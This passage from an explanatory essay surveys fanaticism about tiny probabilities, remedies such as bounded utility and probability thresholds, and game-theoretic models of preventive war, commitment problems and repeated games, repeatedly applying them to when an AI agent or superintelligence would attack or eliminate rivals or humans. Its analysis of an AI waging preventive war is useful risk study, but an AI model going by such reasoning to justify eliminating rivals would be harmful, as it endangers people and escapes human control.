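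Wilkinson's main argument is that the alternatives are worse. Besides rejecting attractive trades like the devil's, people who reject fanaticism may have to let remote events that they cannot affect influence their choices. If the value of the world has a ceiling, the importance of helping someone today depends on how many good lives there have already been, including in ancient Egypt. Two machines that valued lives everywhere in this way, and had the same evidence about a rival, might make different choices about attacking it because they disagreed about how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson adds that people who reject fanaticism may rank two options one way while knowing that they would reverse the ranking whatever they learned about ancient India.

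The main reply is that the principles behind such arguments do not clearly favour fanaticism. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) examines Wilkinson's argument about India and a related one by Beckstead and Thomas, and finds that similar principles also count against fanaticism. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) describes a conflict between two principles. The first is that two gambles are equally good if every possible person has the same prospects in both. The second is that one gamble is better than another if each of its possible outcomes is better than every possible outcome of the other. If gambles can have infinitely many outcomes, both principles can apply to the same pair and contradict each other. A fanatic can avoid this by restricting the principles to finite cases. Tarsney prefers to give up the first principle, which one of the strongest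 arguments for fanaticism depends on.

Tarsney also argues that fanatics make choices that defeat their own aims. A fanatic prefers an undrawn St Petersburg ticket to any prize it could give, so after a draw she would exchange any prize she had won for a new ticket. If she foresees this, she will choose a ticket at the start that is certain to pay less than the one she could have kept. Tarsney concludes that full fanaticism is irrational but that an agent can rationally come very close to it, for instance by having a utility function that levels off only at extremely large values. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that some arguments for fanaticism do not affect the more plausible moderate theories, and that the others raise problems that fanatics share.

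If Tarsney is right, knowing that an agent is rational does not reveal how much it would pay to remove a one-in-a-trillion threat.

### Four remedies

Philosophers and others have proposed several ways to keep tiny probabilities from dominating a decision. The table applies four of them to the rival with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing 10^30 lives. Without one of these remedies, the agent should sacrifice up to 10^18 lives to stop this rival.

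| Remedy | Rule in this example | Most the agent should pay |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded utility | No loss counts for more than a million lives | One millionth of a life |
| Probability threshold | Ignore chances below one in a billion | Nothing |
| Penalty on influence | Divide the chance of deciding the fate of N people by N | One trillionth of a life |
| Discounting | Multiply by γ for each year of delay, with γ = 0.9999 | Practically nothing if the lives are a million years away |

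All four remove the motive to attack in this case, but each fails in others.

**Bounded utility** limits what a mugger can threaten, but it can make a prosperous agent more aggressive. Suppose an agent with wealth x has utility x/(1 + x), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. A rival has a one-in-a-trillion chance of taking everything. The table compares this agent with one whose utility equals its wealth.

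| Wealth | Share of wealth worth giving up, unbounded utility | Share worth giving up, bounded utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 trillionth | 1 millionth |
| 1 billion | 1 trillionth | 0.1% |
| 1 trillion | 1 trillionth | 50% |
| 10 trillion | 1 trillionth | 91% |

The richest bounded agent has almost nothing left to gain and nearly everything to lose, so it is in a similar position to the paperclip machine. Utility that levels off more slowly would weaken this effect, but it would also raise the limit on what a mugger can threaten. Tarsney similarly argues that if the future is already likely to be very good, someone with bounded utility may prefer a tiny reduction in extinction risk to saving a life for certain. Proposals to train AI systems to be risk-averse, which a later section covers, therefore need to specify which risks to avoid.

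**Probability thresholds** date back to at least 1714, when Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who has recently defended the idea, calls it Nicolausian discounting. Its best-known problem is that many small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose an agent ignores chances below one in a million and has 500,000 independent rivals, each with a one-in-two-million chance of destroying it. It ignores every one of them, although the chance that at least one succeeds is about 22 per cent. If it considered them as a group, it might attack them all.

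The same difficulty arises with time. An agent that ignores chances below one in 100,000 and considers one year at a time will leave alone the neighbour that has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining it each year. Over a century, the chance of ruin is about one in 10,000, so an agent that considers the whole century will take the threat seriously and may be willing to attack.

Beckstead and Thomas add that the simplest version fails when every outcome is improbable, which happens if the agent describes outcomes in enough detail. They consider a better version, tail discounting, which ignores the best and worst outcomes of each option up to a fixed total probability, except to break ties. This counts the 500,000 rivals together. But if the value at stake is unbounded, a threat slightly more probable than the threshold can still justify any sacrifice, so a small piece of new evidence could move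 the agent from doing nothing to waging total war.

Tarsney points out that tail discounting does not make an agent ignore tiny added risks when disaster is already fairly likely. Suppose an agent ignores the worst 0.01 per cent of outcomes. In an otherwise safe world, it ignores a rival that adds a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin. But if it already faces a 10 per cent chance of ruin from other causes, it still considers most of the outcomes that involve ruin, so the rival's added risk counts in full.

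A stricter rule would always prefer a sufficiently large sure benefit to any sufficiently small reduction in the probability of disaster. Tarsney proves that this rule produces cyclic preferences. Suppose there are a million equally likely states of the world, and an agent will always accept a one-in-a-million chance of a loss of any size in exchange for one unit for certain. The first deal gives it one unit in every state but takes away a million units in state 1. The second does the same but takes the million from state 2, and so on. The agent considers each deal an improvement, but after a million deals it has gained and lost a million units in every state and is back where it started.

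An agent that ignores probabilities below some threshold may still be concerned about the distant future. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, discounting small probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugging, but Kosonen argues that it does not undermine longtermism, the view that the far future matters most. Some dangers to that future are probable enough to pass any reasonable threshold.

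The economist Robin Hanson suggested **a penalty on influence** in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. If one person can decide the fate of N others, at most a small fraction of all those people can be in such a position. Before considering other evidence, anyone who seems to be in that position should therefore assume that the chance they really are is only about 1/N. Multiplying that chance by the N people affected cancels out N, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

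Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* reports Yudkowsky's objection that this reasoning could penalise a hypothesis even when it is probable enough to deserve attention. If a rival could prevent 10^30 lives, an agent would need evidence favouring that hypothesis by about 10^30 to one before considering it as likely as not, so it might ignore an enemy visibly preparing to attack. The reasoning also depends on counting people who might have been in the agent's place. It gives no reason to doubt a threat to 10^30 paperclips, because paperclips do not make decisions. To apply it, an agent that cared only about its own reward would have to count moments of its life instead of people.

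Discounting limits the value of a distant future but has little effect on an enormous loss in the near future. Bostrom's mugger promises to pay the next day, and an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per day still gives that reward 99 per cent of its full weight. A mugger who has to pay later can promise more. Discounting also has a moral drawback. At γ = 0.99 per year, preventing one death today counts for as much as preventing about 23,000 deaths in a thousand years.

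### When every reasonable theory agrees

Tarsney argues that these remedies often make less difference than they seem to, because people are very uncertain about the value of things they cannot affect. The argument relies only on stochastic dominance, which requires an agent to prefer one option to another if the first option gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance for some levels.

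Suppose the total value of the world is uncertain by about a billion lives, partly because nobody knows how many people lived in the past or how well their lives went. Saving one life for certain then raises the chance of reaching any given total by roughly one in a billion. If very high and very low totals are likely enough, an action with a two-in-a-billion chance of saving an astronomical number of lives raises that chance by more. The second action is then better under any theory that respects stochastic dominance, including most versions of bounded utility and tail discounting.

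As a rough rule, the long shot wins if its probability exceeds the number of lives the alternative would save, divided by the spread of uncertainty about the rest of the world. With a spread of a billion lives, an agent would have to act against the one-in-a-trillion rival if the alternative would save less than a thousandth of a life, but not if it would save a whole life. Tarsney thinks the real spread is much wider once animals count, which would raise this threshold. The result assumes that an agent adds up the value of all lives, wherever and whenever they occur. A machine that cared only about its own future reward would have far less background uncertainty, so stochastic dominance would seldom require it to act on such small chances.

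### Attacking carries tiny risks too

So far the calculations have included a tiny chance that leaving the rival alone leads to disaster, but no such chance for attacking it. An attack could also lead to disaster. The rival might have a powerful unknown ally, its weapons might go off when it is struck, or the agent might have misunderstood the situation and destroyed something its own future depended on. Early commenters on *Pascal's Mugging* raised this symmetry objection. One asked why refusing to pay the mugger should make the threatened deaths more likely and not less, and compared the choice to typing "QWERTYUIOP". Typing those letters could conceivably cause vast suffering in some other world, but it could just as conceivably prevent it.

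Let p₀ be the probability of disaster if the agent leaves the rival alone, p₁ the probability if it attacks, V the value of the future and c the ordinary cost of attacking. The agent should attack if

(p₀ − p₁)V > c.

The symmetry objection brings ordinary concerns back into the decision only if p₀ and p₁ match almost exactly. If V is 10^30 lives, the ordinary loss c is a billion lives and p₀ is one in a trillion, then c decides the matter only if p₀ and p₁ differ by less than 10^−21, which is a billionth of p₀. Yudkowsky anticipated this, arguing that an AI that calculated precisely would follow whatever tiny differences remained between the probabilities.

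The two probabilities may match when the agent has no evidence connecting its action with either result, as with the typed letters. Another commenter replied that a threat is different, because people who make threats carry them out more often than chance would predict. A third answered that someone who begins with an outrageous lie for profit has given good reason not to believe the rest. The probabilities also differ if a rival has shown hostility or is building weapons, or if the agent knows from experience how its own attacks tend to turn out.

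When a rival is dangerous only in the sense that anything might be, the evidence usually favours leaving it alone. An unprovoked attack is a known cause of retaliation, while the rival's future hostility is only a possibility. Suppose there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the rival will destroy the future the agent wants to protect, and a one-in-a-billion chance that it has an ally able to destroy that future in revenge. Attacking is then about a thousand times as dangerous as doing nothing. To justify an attack, the agent would have to be more than 99.9999999999 per cent sure that the attack would not itself bring about the disaster, and hardly any large military operation could meet that standard.

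An agent that takes tiny probabilities seriously may therefore be extremely cautious about violence, but it may also change course suddenly. If it lowered its estimate of the chance of an avenging ally from one in a billion to one in a quadrillion, attacking would again look much safer than waiting. Neither the agent nor its designers could estimate such chances accurately, so errors in its estimates might determine what it did. Spying on the rival or negotiating with it would often be a better first step than attacking, since either might reveal more about the danger with less risk of provoking it.

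The same sensitivity would make the agent easy to exploit. A rival could demand payment for staying harmless, and the agent should pay almost anything if paying reduced the danger even slightly more than fighting. Such a demand can rest on plausible claims instead of magic. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* imagines a stranger in a pub who asks for a pint by appealing to humanity's long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it.

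## Preventive war: why a longer future can provoke attack

Making concessions to a rival should usually leave a state better off than fighting it. War destroys things that both sides want, so if they agree on how a war would probably end, they could divide the prize in the same proportions and keep what the war would have destroyed. Suppose two states dispute a province worth 100, each has an even chance of winning it, and a war would cost each of them 20. Each can expect 30 from fighting, so both should prefer any division that gives each more than 30.

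In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why rational leaders ever fail to find such a division. One reason is that each side knows more about its own strength and resolve than the other does, and may gain by bluffing. Another is a commitment problem, in which one side cannot bind itself to keep the bargain later. This can lead to war even when both sides know everything relevant.

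### A bargain the rising side cannot keep

In Fearon's model, two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period. One of them is growing stronger. In each period the rising state demands a share, and the declining state either accepts what is left or goes to war. The winner of a war takes the whole prize from then on, and the declining state pays a one-time cost c for fighting. The rising state would win a war today with probability p₁, and a war in any later period with a higher probability, p₂. Both states discount the future by δ. The declining state can reason as follows:

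1. Fighting now is worth (1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c.
2. From the next period on, the rising state will demand p₂ + c(1 − δ), the largest share that the declining state would accept without fighting. Peace will then be worth no more to the declining state than a war at the new odds, which is (1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c.
3. The most that the rising state can offer today is the whole prize. Accepting is therefore worth at most 1 + δ[(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c].
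4. Fighting now is better than accepting even the whole prize if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) points out that a higher discount factor makes this condition easier to meet. The table shows the effect when the rising state's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.7 and war costs 0.2.

| Discount factor δ | δp₂ − p₁ | c(1 − δ)² | Value of fighting now | Value of accepting the whole prize now | Result |
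|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.09 | 0.098 | 0.80 | 1.07 | Peace |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.20 | 1.20 | Indifferent |
| 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.018 | 2.13 | 1.56 | War |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.002 | 6.80 | 3.52 | War |

The rising state can compensate the declining state only with today's prize, which is worth 1 however patient the declining state is. But the declining state loses from its weaker position in every later period, so its total loss is larger the further ahead it looks.

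Both states know that war is wasteful here. If δ is 0.7 and war reduces each state's payoff by 0.2, both would gain more from a permanent division giving the rising state 30 per cent. The declining state would get 2.33 instead of 2.13, and the rising state 1 instead of 0.8. But once its chance of winning a war reached 70 per cent, the rising state could demand 76 per cent, and its rival would give in. Fearon notes that the declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight next period instead of accepting worse terms, its bargaining position would not weaken and it would not need to fight today.

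The rising state in this model never plans to attack. Its rival goes to war because it fears the peace terms it would otherwise have to accept. Fearon's example is the Gulf War of 1991. The United States did not expect Iraq to invade it after conquering Kuwait and perhaps Saudi Arabia, but it feared the influence one state would gain by controlling so much oil. A patient agent may therefore have a motive to disable a rival that will never be violent, if that rival will later be able to demand better terms.

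Limiting the rival's growth might help, but better information about its intentions would not, because the declining state already knows them. In the example with δ = 0.7, the declining state would accept peace if the rising state's chance of winning stopped at about 0.45. The rising state would then expect 1.2 instead of the 0.8 it gets from war, so it should be willing to limit its own growth. Fearon suggests that this may explain "compensation" in classical European diplomacy, in which states that gained territory arranged for others to gain some too. Such a limit has to be visible and hard to reverse, or it would be another promise the rising state could break. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build artificial superintelligence, where a lead might bring a very large and sudden shift in power.

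### How fast a rise has to be

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and preventive wars. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting. Powell describes the dangerous shifts as large and rapid, but whether a shift is rapid depends on the declining state's horizon. Suppose the rise from 0.3 to 0.7 happens in equal steps, with a new round of bargaining each period and everything else as in Fearon's model.

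| Time the rise takes | Effective horizon above which the declining state attacks |
|---|---|
| 1 period | 2 periods |
| 10 periods | 9 periods |
| 100 periods | 77 periods |

In each case the declining state attacks at the first step or not at all. A government that looks four years ahead can tolerate a rival that takes a century to overtake it, but would attack at once if it looked a century ahead.

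The cost of war makes little difference to whether a patient state attacks. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning is about to go from 30 to 31 per cent. If war costs a fifth of one period's prize, the declining state attacks when its effective horizon is longer than about 32 periods. That threshold rises to about 36 periods if war costs 2 periods' prizes and 63 if it costs 20, so a hundredfold increase in cost roughly doubles the horizon required.

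Powell objects to the assumption behind these figures. In Fearon's model the cost of war is paid once, so it shrinks to nothing beside an endless stream of prizes as δ approaches 1. Powell thinks it more natural to suppose that war destroys a fraction d of the prize for good. In Powell's version, a very patient declining state fights only if

(p₂ − p₁)(1 − d) > d.

If war would permanently destroy a tenth of the prize, the rival's chance of winning must rise by more than 11 percentage points to provoke an attack. If war would destroy a fifth, it must rise by more than 25 points. Lasting destruction therefore limits the effect of patience, while one-time costs do not.

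This protection also depends on who makes the offers. In Powell's model, the declining state makes them and so keeps whatever the two sides save by avoiding war. If the rising state makes them, as in Fearon's model, it takes all of those savings after the shift. A patient enough declining state then attacks over a rise of any size, even when the war's destruction is permanent. A declining state has less reason to fight if it expects to keep some control over the terms of future bargains, for instance through a veto in an international body.

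### Tingley's experiment

Tingley tested Fearon's condition on students in 2009, using the values in the first table. In each pair, player A offered player B a share of a prize worth a dollar per period. If B rejected the offer, both players paid 20 cents and a computer drew a winner, who received the whole prize for as long as the game lasted. A had a 30 per cent chance of winning this draw in the first period and a 70 per cent chance from the second period on. The discount factor was the probability that the game continued after each period, which was 0.7 in one treatment and 0.3 in the other, with 36 people in each. Each participant played everyone else in the session once and then repeated the whole cycle.

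According to the theory, B should reject every first offer in the long game, even the entire dollar. In the short game, A should offer 73 cents and B should accept. The actual difference in rejection rates between the two games was much smaller.

| First offers considered | Rejected, long future (δ = 0.7) | Rejected, short future (δ = 0.3) | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, first cycle | 54% | 55% | 0.38 |
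| All, second cycle | 63% | 51% | 0.08 |
| All, both cycles | 58% | 53% | 0.24 |
| 70 cents or more, first cycle | 43% | 24% | below 0.05 |
| 70 cents or more, second cycle | 61% | 35% | below 0.01 |

Tingley concentrates on the second cycle, when players had some experience of the game. Even there, the difference across all offers is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The evidence from generous offers is clearer and appears in both cycles.

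Low offers help explain the many rejections in the short game, which makes those rejections less damaging to the theory. A players offered an average of 56 cents in the first cycle and 63 in the second. B could expect 80 cents from fighting at once and only about 7 cents from later periods if it kept the peace, so it was right to turn down anything below 73 cents. Generous offers are therefore a fairer test of how B players responded to the length of the future. B players responded in the predicted direction, but many did not follow the theory. In the second cycle of the long game, they accepted 39 per cent of offers of 70 cents or more, although accepting 70 cents reduced B's expected earnings from $2.13 to $1.26.

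Players may need time to see the danger in a good first offer. In a follow-up, students on a game theory course played the long game either before or after a lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture were 9 percentage points more likely to reject the first offer, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −5 to 25 points, so the lecture may have had no effect.

The experiment varied the chance that the game would continue, not the players' patience. The two are equivalent for a player who cares only about expected earnings, but the results do not show that people who are more patient by temperament are more inclined to fight. The incentive to fight also depends on the game having no fixed end. Tingley notes that if the same game had exactly two periods, B should not start a war even at δ = 0.7, because B can have the whole dollar today and would be weak for only one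 period.

### When victory brings a lasting advantage

A long future can favour war even if neither side is rising. Two equal rivals may have to stay armed for as long as both survive, and a decisive war would end that expense.

In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) modeled conflict over time and showed that agents can waste more resources on arming when they value the future more. This waste also increases with their initial resources, how fast those resources can grow, and how effective conflict is. The model does not distinguish open war from armed peace. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) drew this distinction in a model with a fixed number of periods and found that war could break out without misperception or hidden information.

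McBride and Skaperdas (2005), in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, extend the argument to an endless future. Two groups compete for a country's output in each period. They can agree on how to share it, but they cannot make an enforceable agreement to disarm, so both keep paying for weapons. A war destroys part of one period's output and eliminates the loser, after which the winner takes everything and no longer needs to arm. Let R be what the two groups together spend on arms per period, and D the output that a war would destroy. No division of the output can prevent war if

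δR/(1 − δ) > D.

The left side of the condition is the discounted cost of all future arming. If the groups spend 10 per period on arms and a war would destroy 200, war breaks out when their effective horizon is longer than 21 periods. McBride and Skaperdas expect the condition to hold more often in poor countries, where there is less output to destroy. Powell describes a similar choice between paying forever to deter an attack and paying once to try to eliminate the threat.

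Patience also makes an armed peace more expensive if the groups can choose how much to arm. A longer future makes victory more valuable, so each side buys more weapons to improve its chances. If a war would destroy half of one period's output, raising the discount factor δ from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles each side's spending on weapons. If each group's chance of winning also equals its share of all the weapons, peace fails at any δ above about 0.44.

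These results depend on how long the advantage from victory lasts. In the example with R = 10 and D = 200, suppose the loser recovers after 15 periods and both sides have to arm again. A war then saves at most 150 and destroys 200, so even perfectly patient groups should stay at peace.

*Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009), a draft of an article published in 2014, tests the model on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each pair of players competed for 100 points per round, and arming took 30 points from each player. At the start, each player chose either "split" or "flip". If both chose to split, they shared the prize equally and each earned 20 points in every round. If either chose to flip, a random draw picked a winner. The winner made 40 points in the first round and 100 in each later one, while the loser lost 30 points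 in the first round and got nothing afterwards. The experimenters varied the chance that the game would continue after each round.

| Chance of another round | Expected points if both split | Expected points if either flips | Players who chose to flip | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Flipping has the higher expected payoff when the chance of another round is above one third. Players therefore changed their behaviour at about the right point, and the difference between no chance of another round and some chance is far too large to be due to chance alone. The difference between 0.5 and 0.75 is not statistically significant, and it came entirely from the one session in which the probability only rose, where the share choosing to flip went from 22 to 51 to 73 per cent.

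This effect is much larger than Tingley's, probably because the decision was simpler. Players did not have to bargain or foresee a rival's future demands, since the experimenters fixed the terms of the settlement. They also had no reason to fear each other, because once one player chose to flip, the other's choice made no difference. The experiment shows that most people will accept a risky contest when a longer future raises its expected payoff. It is weaker evidence about governments, which must work out the payoffs for themselves and face losses much worse than 30 points.

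### Mutual fear

None of these models includes an advantage for the side that attacks first. Fearon adds one with a story about two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Meeting repeatedly does not help, because the victim cannot retaliate.

Suppose that a state wins with probability p_f if it strikes first and p_s if it strikes second. When the prize lasts forever and war has a one-time cost, no division can satisfy both sides if

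p_f − p_s > (1 − δ)C,

where C is the combined cost of war to the two sides. If striking first raises the chance of winning from 40 to 60 per cent, and war costs each side one period's whole prize, stable peace is impossible once their effective horizon exceeds 10 periods. Patience is harmless if the destruction lasts. With the same first-strike advantage, Powell's version of the model allows a stable peace at any discount factor if war would permanently destroy at least a sixth of the prize.

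Powell argues that this preemptive problem is closely related to the preventive one. A state that decides to negotiate gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 had extreme views about the value of attacking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. Fearon thinks such advantages are more likely to worsen other disputes by leaving fewer bargains that both sides would keep.

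Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack can arise even if neither side would attack unprovoked. Fearon thinks two governments with no other quarrel could very likely solve this problem by talking, and he cites Powell's 1989 argument that no such spiral of fear can arise between rational adversaries. If they are right, the fear must have some further cause, such as doubt about what the other side wants.

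Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, study this kind of doubt by simulating two civilisations in space. Each civilisation's technology improves over time, and the stronger can destroy the weaker if it is within reach. A civilisation loses 1 unit of utility if it is destroyed. A mildly moral civilisation also loses 0.1 units if it attacks, while a selfish one loses nothing. The most revealing experiments involve a strong civilisation that believes a weaker one may overtake it. Kuusela and Roy call its attacks pre-emptive, although they are preventive in the usual sense.

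A selfish civilisation always attacked. A mildly moral one never attacked if it knew the other was also mildly moral and treated it as a rational agent. If it thought there was an even chance the other was selfish, it attacked in 14 to 23 per cent of runs when it was at least 75 per cent sure of being overtaken, and in at most 6 per cent otherwise. The margin of error on the 23 per cent figure is nearly 25 percentage points, so that rate is very uncertain.

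Despite the paper's title, thinking about how a rival would reason sometimes prevented attacks. A mildly moral civilisation that assumed its rival acted at random became more likely to attack as it grew surer of being overtaken. If it instead considered the rival's motives, it realised that a mildly moral rival would gain nothing by attacking it later, which reassured it unless the rival might be selfish.

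The simulation makes attack unusually attractive, because strikes arrive instantly, destroy a weaker target completely and have no witnesses. Kuusela and Roy cite another study, which argues against attacking because the target might have become stronger than the attacker by the time the weapons arrived, survivors might want revenge, and other civilisations might decide that they do not want a violent neighbour. The main experiments do not vary patience, but they suggest that planning depth matters. In runs where attacking carried no penalty, the weaker civilisation was often so far behind that the stronger one could not plan far enough ahead to see any benefit in an early strike. It still attacked frequently, because it lost nothing by doing so.

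### Looking for the effect in history

Philip Streich and Jack Levy predicted in 2007, in a passage that Tingley quotes, that a declining actor's incentive to go to war now grows with the weight it gives to the future. To test this, historians would need cases of decline in which some leaders looked further ahead than others.

Preventive motives seem to be common. Fearon cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the Great Powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The length of some wars also suggests that commitment problems matter. According to Powell, 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and 39 lasted at least ten. After several years of fighting, both sides should know a good deal about each other's strength and resolve, so fear that the other side would break a peace agreement explains continued fighting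 better than hidden information does. But these figures don't measure how patient the leaders were.

The First World War can support either view of patience. Tingley reports Stephen Van Evera's argument that a short time horizon helped to destroy cooperation in 1914, because many Europeans expected that war or a peaceful shift in power would soon decide who controlled the continent. Yet the same leaders also worried about who would dominate Europe in the long run, which is a reason to fight only for someone with a long horizon. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that even after trench warfare had reached a stalemate and both sides knew how costly the war was, they may have kept fighting for the chance of lasting dominance.

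The theory also implies that short time horizons discourage preventive war, and evidence from the 1930s fits this. Norrin Ripsman and Levy, writing about British and French appeasement of Germany, observe that democratic leaders tend to have short time horizons, which weakens their incentive to act against future threats. In *Over the Horizon* (2017), David Edelstein argues more broadly that leaders of established powers often put off confronting a rising state because cooperation brings benefits now, while the threat is distant and uncertain. His cases include the responses to Germany in the late nineteenth century and between the world wars. In Fearon's model, too, an impatient state accepts a good offer today and leaves its successors to deal with the consequences. However, uncertainty about Germany's intentions would also have encouraged delay, so it is hard to tell how much short horizons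 contributed.

Otto von Bismarck once said that no government that thought war inevitable would be foolish enough to let the enemy choose the moment. He later compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death", a change Levy describes as growing caution. Bismarck may have cared about Germany's distant future as much as ever but become less sure that the wars he feared would happen.

Patience can also cause conflict without causing an attack. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that a long future makes agreements easier to enforce but harder to reach, because states bargain harder over terms that will last. Suppose two governments can divide the benefits of a treaty 60–40 in either direction and get nothing until they agree. At δ = 0.9, holding out for one more period is worthwhile if the other side has more than a 22 per cent chance of giving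 way. At δ = 0.99, a 2 per cent chance is enough. Fearon uses this argument to explain the arms competition of the early Cold War. Two patient rivals might therefore spend decades in a costly standoff that a historian could easily count as evidence that patience keeps the peace.

Measuring patience directly is harder still. Fearon, Levy and Ripsman all acknowledge the problem, and Tingley gives it as a reason for using laboratory experiments. In 2009, David Bearce and two colleagues tried to estimate the shadow of the future between pairs of states. They assumed that it was longer when the states belonged to more of the same international organisations, when their economies were growing faster, and when their next elections were further away. Tingley doubts that these measures isolate the shadow of the future from other influences. Shared organisations and economic growth also give states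 more to lose from war, so pairs that score highly might stay at peace even if their leaders were no more farsighted than other leaders.

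## When a longer future restrains attack

Two parties that expect to deal with each other for a long time can each threaten to end a profitable peace. Suppose two neighbours choose each period whether to trade or raid. Each earns 3 if both trade and 1 if both raid. If only one raids, the raider earns 5 and the victim earns nothing. In a single round of this prisoner's dilemma, each neighbour does better by raiding whatever the other does, so both raid and earn 1 instead of 3.

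If the game repeats with no known end, each neighbour can follow a grim trigger strategy, which means trading until the other raids and then raiding forever. Trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), while a raid brings 5 once and 1 in every later period. Peace is stable if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which holds when δ is at least 0.5. In general, δ must be at least (a − c)/(a − d), where a is the payoff from a successful raid, c the payoff from peace and d the payoff once both sides are hostile. With δ = 0.3, trading is worth 4.3 and raiding 5.4. With δ = 0.9, trading is worth 30 and raiding 14.

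Patience makes this peace possible but does not guarantee it. Two neighbours who expect each other to raid will both raid, however patient they are. If both know which round is the last, neither has a reason to trade in it, so raiding in the round before loses them no future trade. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so neither has a reason to trade even in the first.

The threat also depends on the victim surviving to carry it out. Suppose a raid destroys a trading neighbour with probability e, and that the raider would then earn 3 per period alone, as much as it did in peace. The minimum discount factor for stable peace is then 1/(2 − e), which is 0.67 if half of raids are fatal and 0.91 if nine in ten are. If every raid is fatal, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. But if losing its trading partner would reduce the raider's earnings to 2 per period, peace is stable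 from δ = 0.67 even when every raid is fatal.

### When one side can eliminate the other

Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023), in *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace*, model a repeated game between two countries in which one can eliminate the other. Some earlier models of decisive war, including McBride and Skaperdas's, left out strategies that punish past behaviour, so they could not show whether the threat of punishment would keep the peace. Caro-Burnett and colleagues include these strategies and assume that the countries always find the best agreement they can sustain.

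In each period, the countries compete for a resource. Each buys weapons, which last for one period, and sees what the other has bought. They can then settle, dividing the resource in proportion to their weapons, or fight, with chances of winning in the same proportion. War destroys part of the resource. Two unarmed countries share the resource equally, but if only one has weapons, even a single gun is enough to win.

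Suppose the resource is worth 100 and war destroys 20. Disarmed peace gives each country 50 per period. A country that cheats wins 80 at once. Both countries then arm and fight in every later period, earning 20 each. Disarmed peace is therefore stable if the discount factor δ is at least (80 − 50)/(80 − 20), or 0.5. If war destroyed nothing, the threshold would be two thirds.

The model then adds occasional opportunities for elimination. When one arises, the winner of a war can pay a cost X to remove the loser and take the whole resource from then on. A country that attacks an unarmed rival at such a moment gives up half the resource per period and gets all of it in every later period. To deter this, the cost must satisfy

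X ≥ R[θ + H/2 − 1],

where R is the value of the resource, θ is the share that survives a war and H is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − δ). Each extra period of horizon raises the necessary cost by half a period's resource. No fixed cost is enough as δ approaches 1.

The table applies the model's formulas to an example in which war destroys 20 per cent of the resource, elimination uses up two periods' worth of it, and each period has a 10 per cent chance of an opportunity. In the last column, an eliminated country recovers after 50 periods on average.

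| Discount factor δ | Effective horizon | Elimination impossible | Elimination permanent | Loser eventually recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 | Armed peace | Armed peace | Armed peace |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | Disarmed peace | Disarmed peace | Disarmed peace |
| 0.85 | 6.7 | Disarmed peace | Peace, but both arm at each opportunity | Peace, but both arm at each opportunity |
| 0.95 | 20 | Disarmed peace | War at the first opportunity | War at each opportunity |
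| 0.99 | 100 | Disarmed peace | War at the first opportunity | Disarmed peace |

In all three cases, some patience makes disarmament possible. When elimination is permanent, more patience makes it impossible again. At δ = 0.85 the countries can still avoid war by arming at the dangerous moments, because an armed rival is harder to eliminate. At δ = 0.95 arming no longer prevents war. The countries cooperate until the first opportunity, then fight one decisive war, after which the winner lives in peace alone. Each side spends a quarter of the prize on weapons for this war. In the limit of perfect patience, each country can expect only half of what permanent disarmed peace would have given it.

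If the loser can recover, a long enough horizon restores peace. In the example, disarmed peace becomes possible again when the effective horizon exceeds about 82 periods. The winner's time in sole control is then a small part of the future it cares about, and a long period of hostility follows the loser's return. Caro-Burnett and colleagues cite Napoleon's return from Elba and Iraq's rebuilding in the decade after the 1991 Gulf War as cases of temporary elimination. In practice, an attacker has to judge beforehand whether its victim will recover, and one that wrongly expects a permanent victory will be too ready to fight.

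### A ruler that lives off its subjects

An attacker that depends on what its victim produces can have a reason to hold back even if the victim cannot retaliate. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) argues on this basis that a superintelligent machine with no concern for human welfare might still leave people with enough to live on. It adapts the economist Mancur Olson's work on predatory governments, in which a secure ruler takes less than everything because a ruined population pays no taxes.

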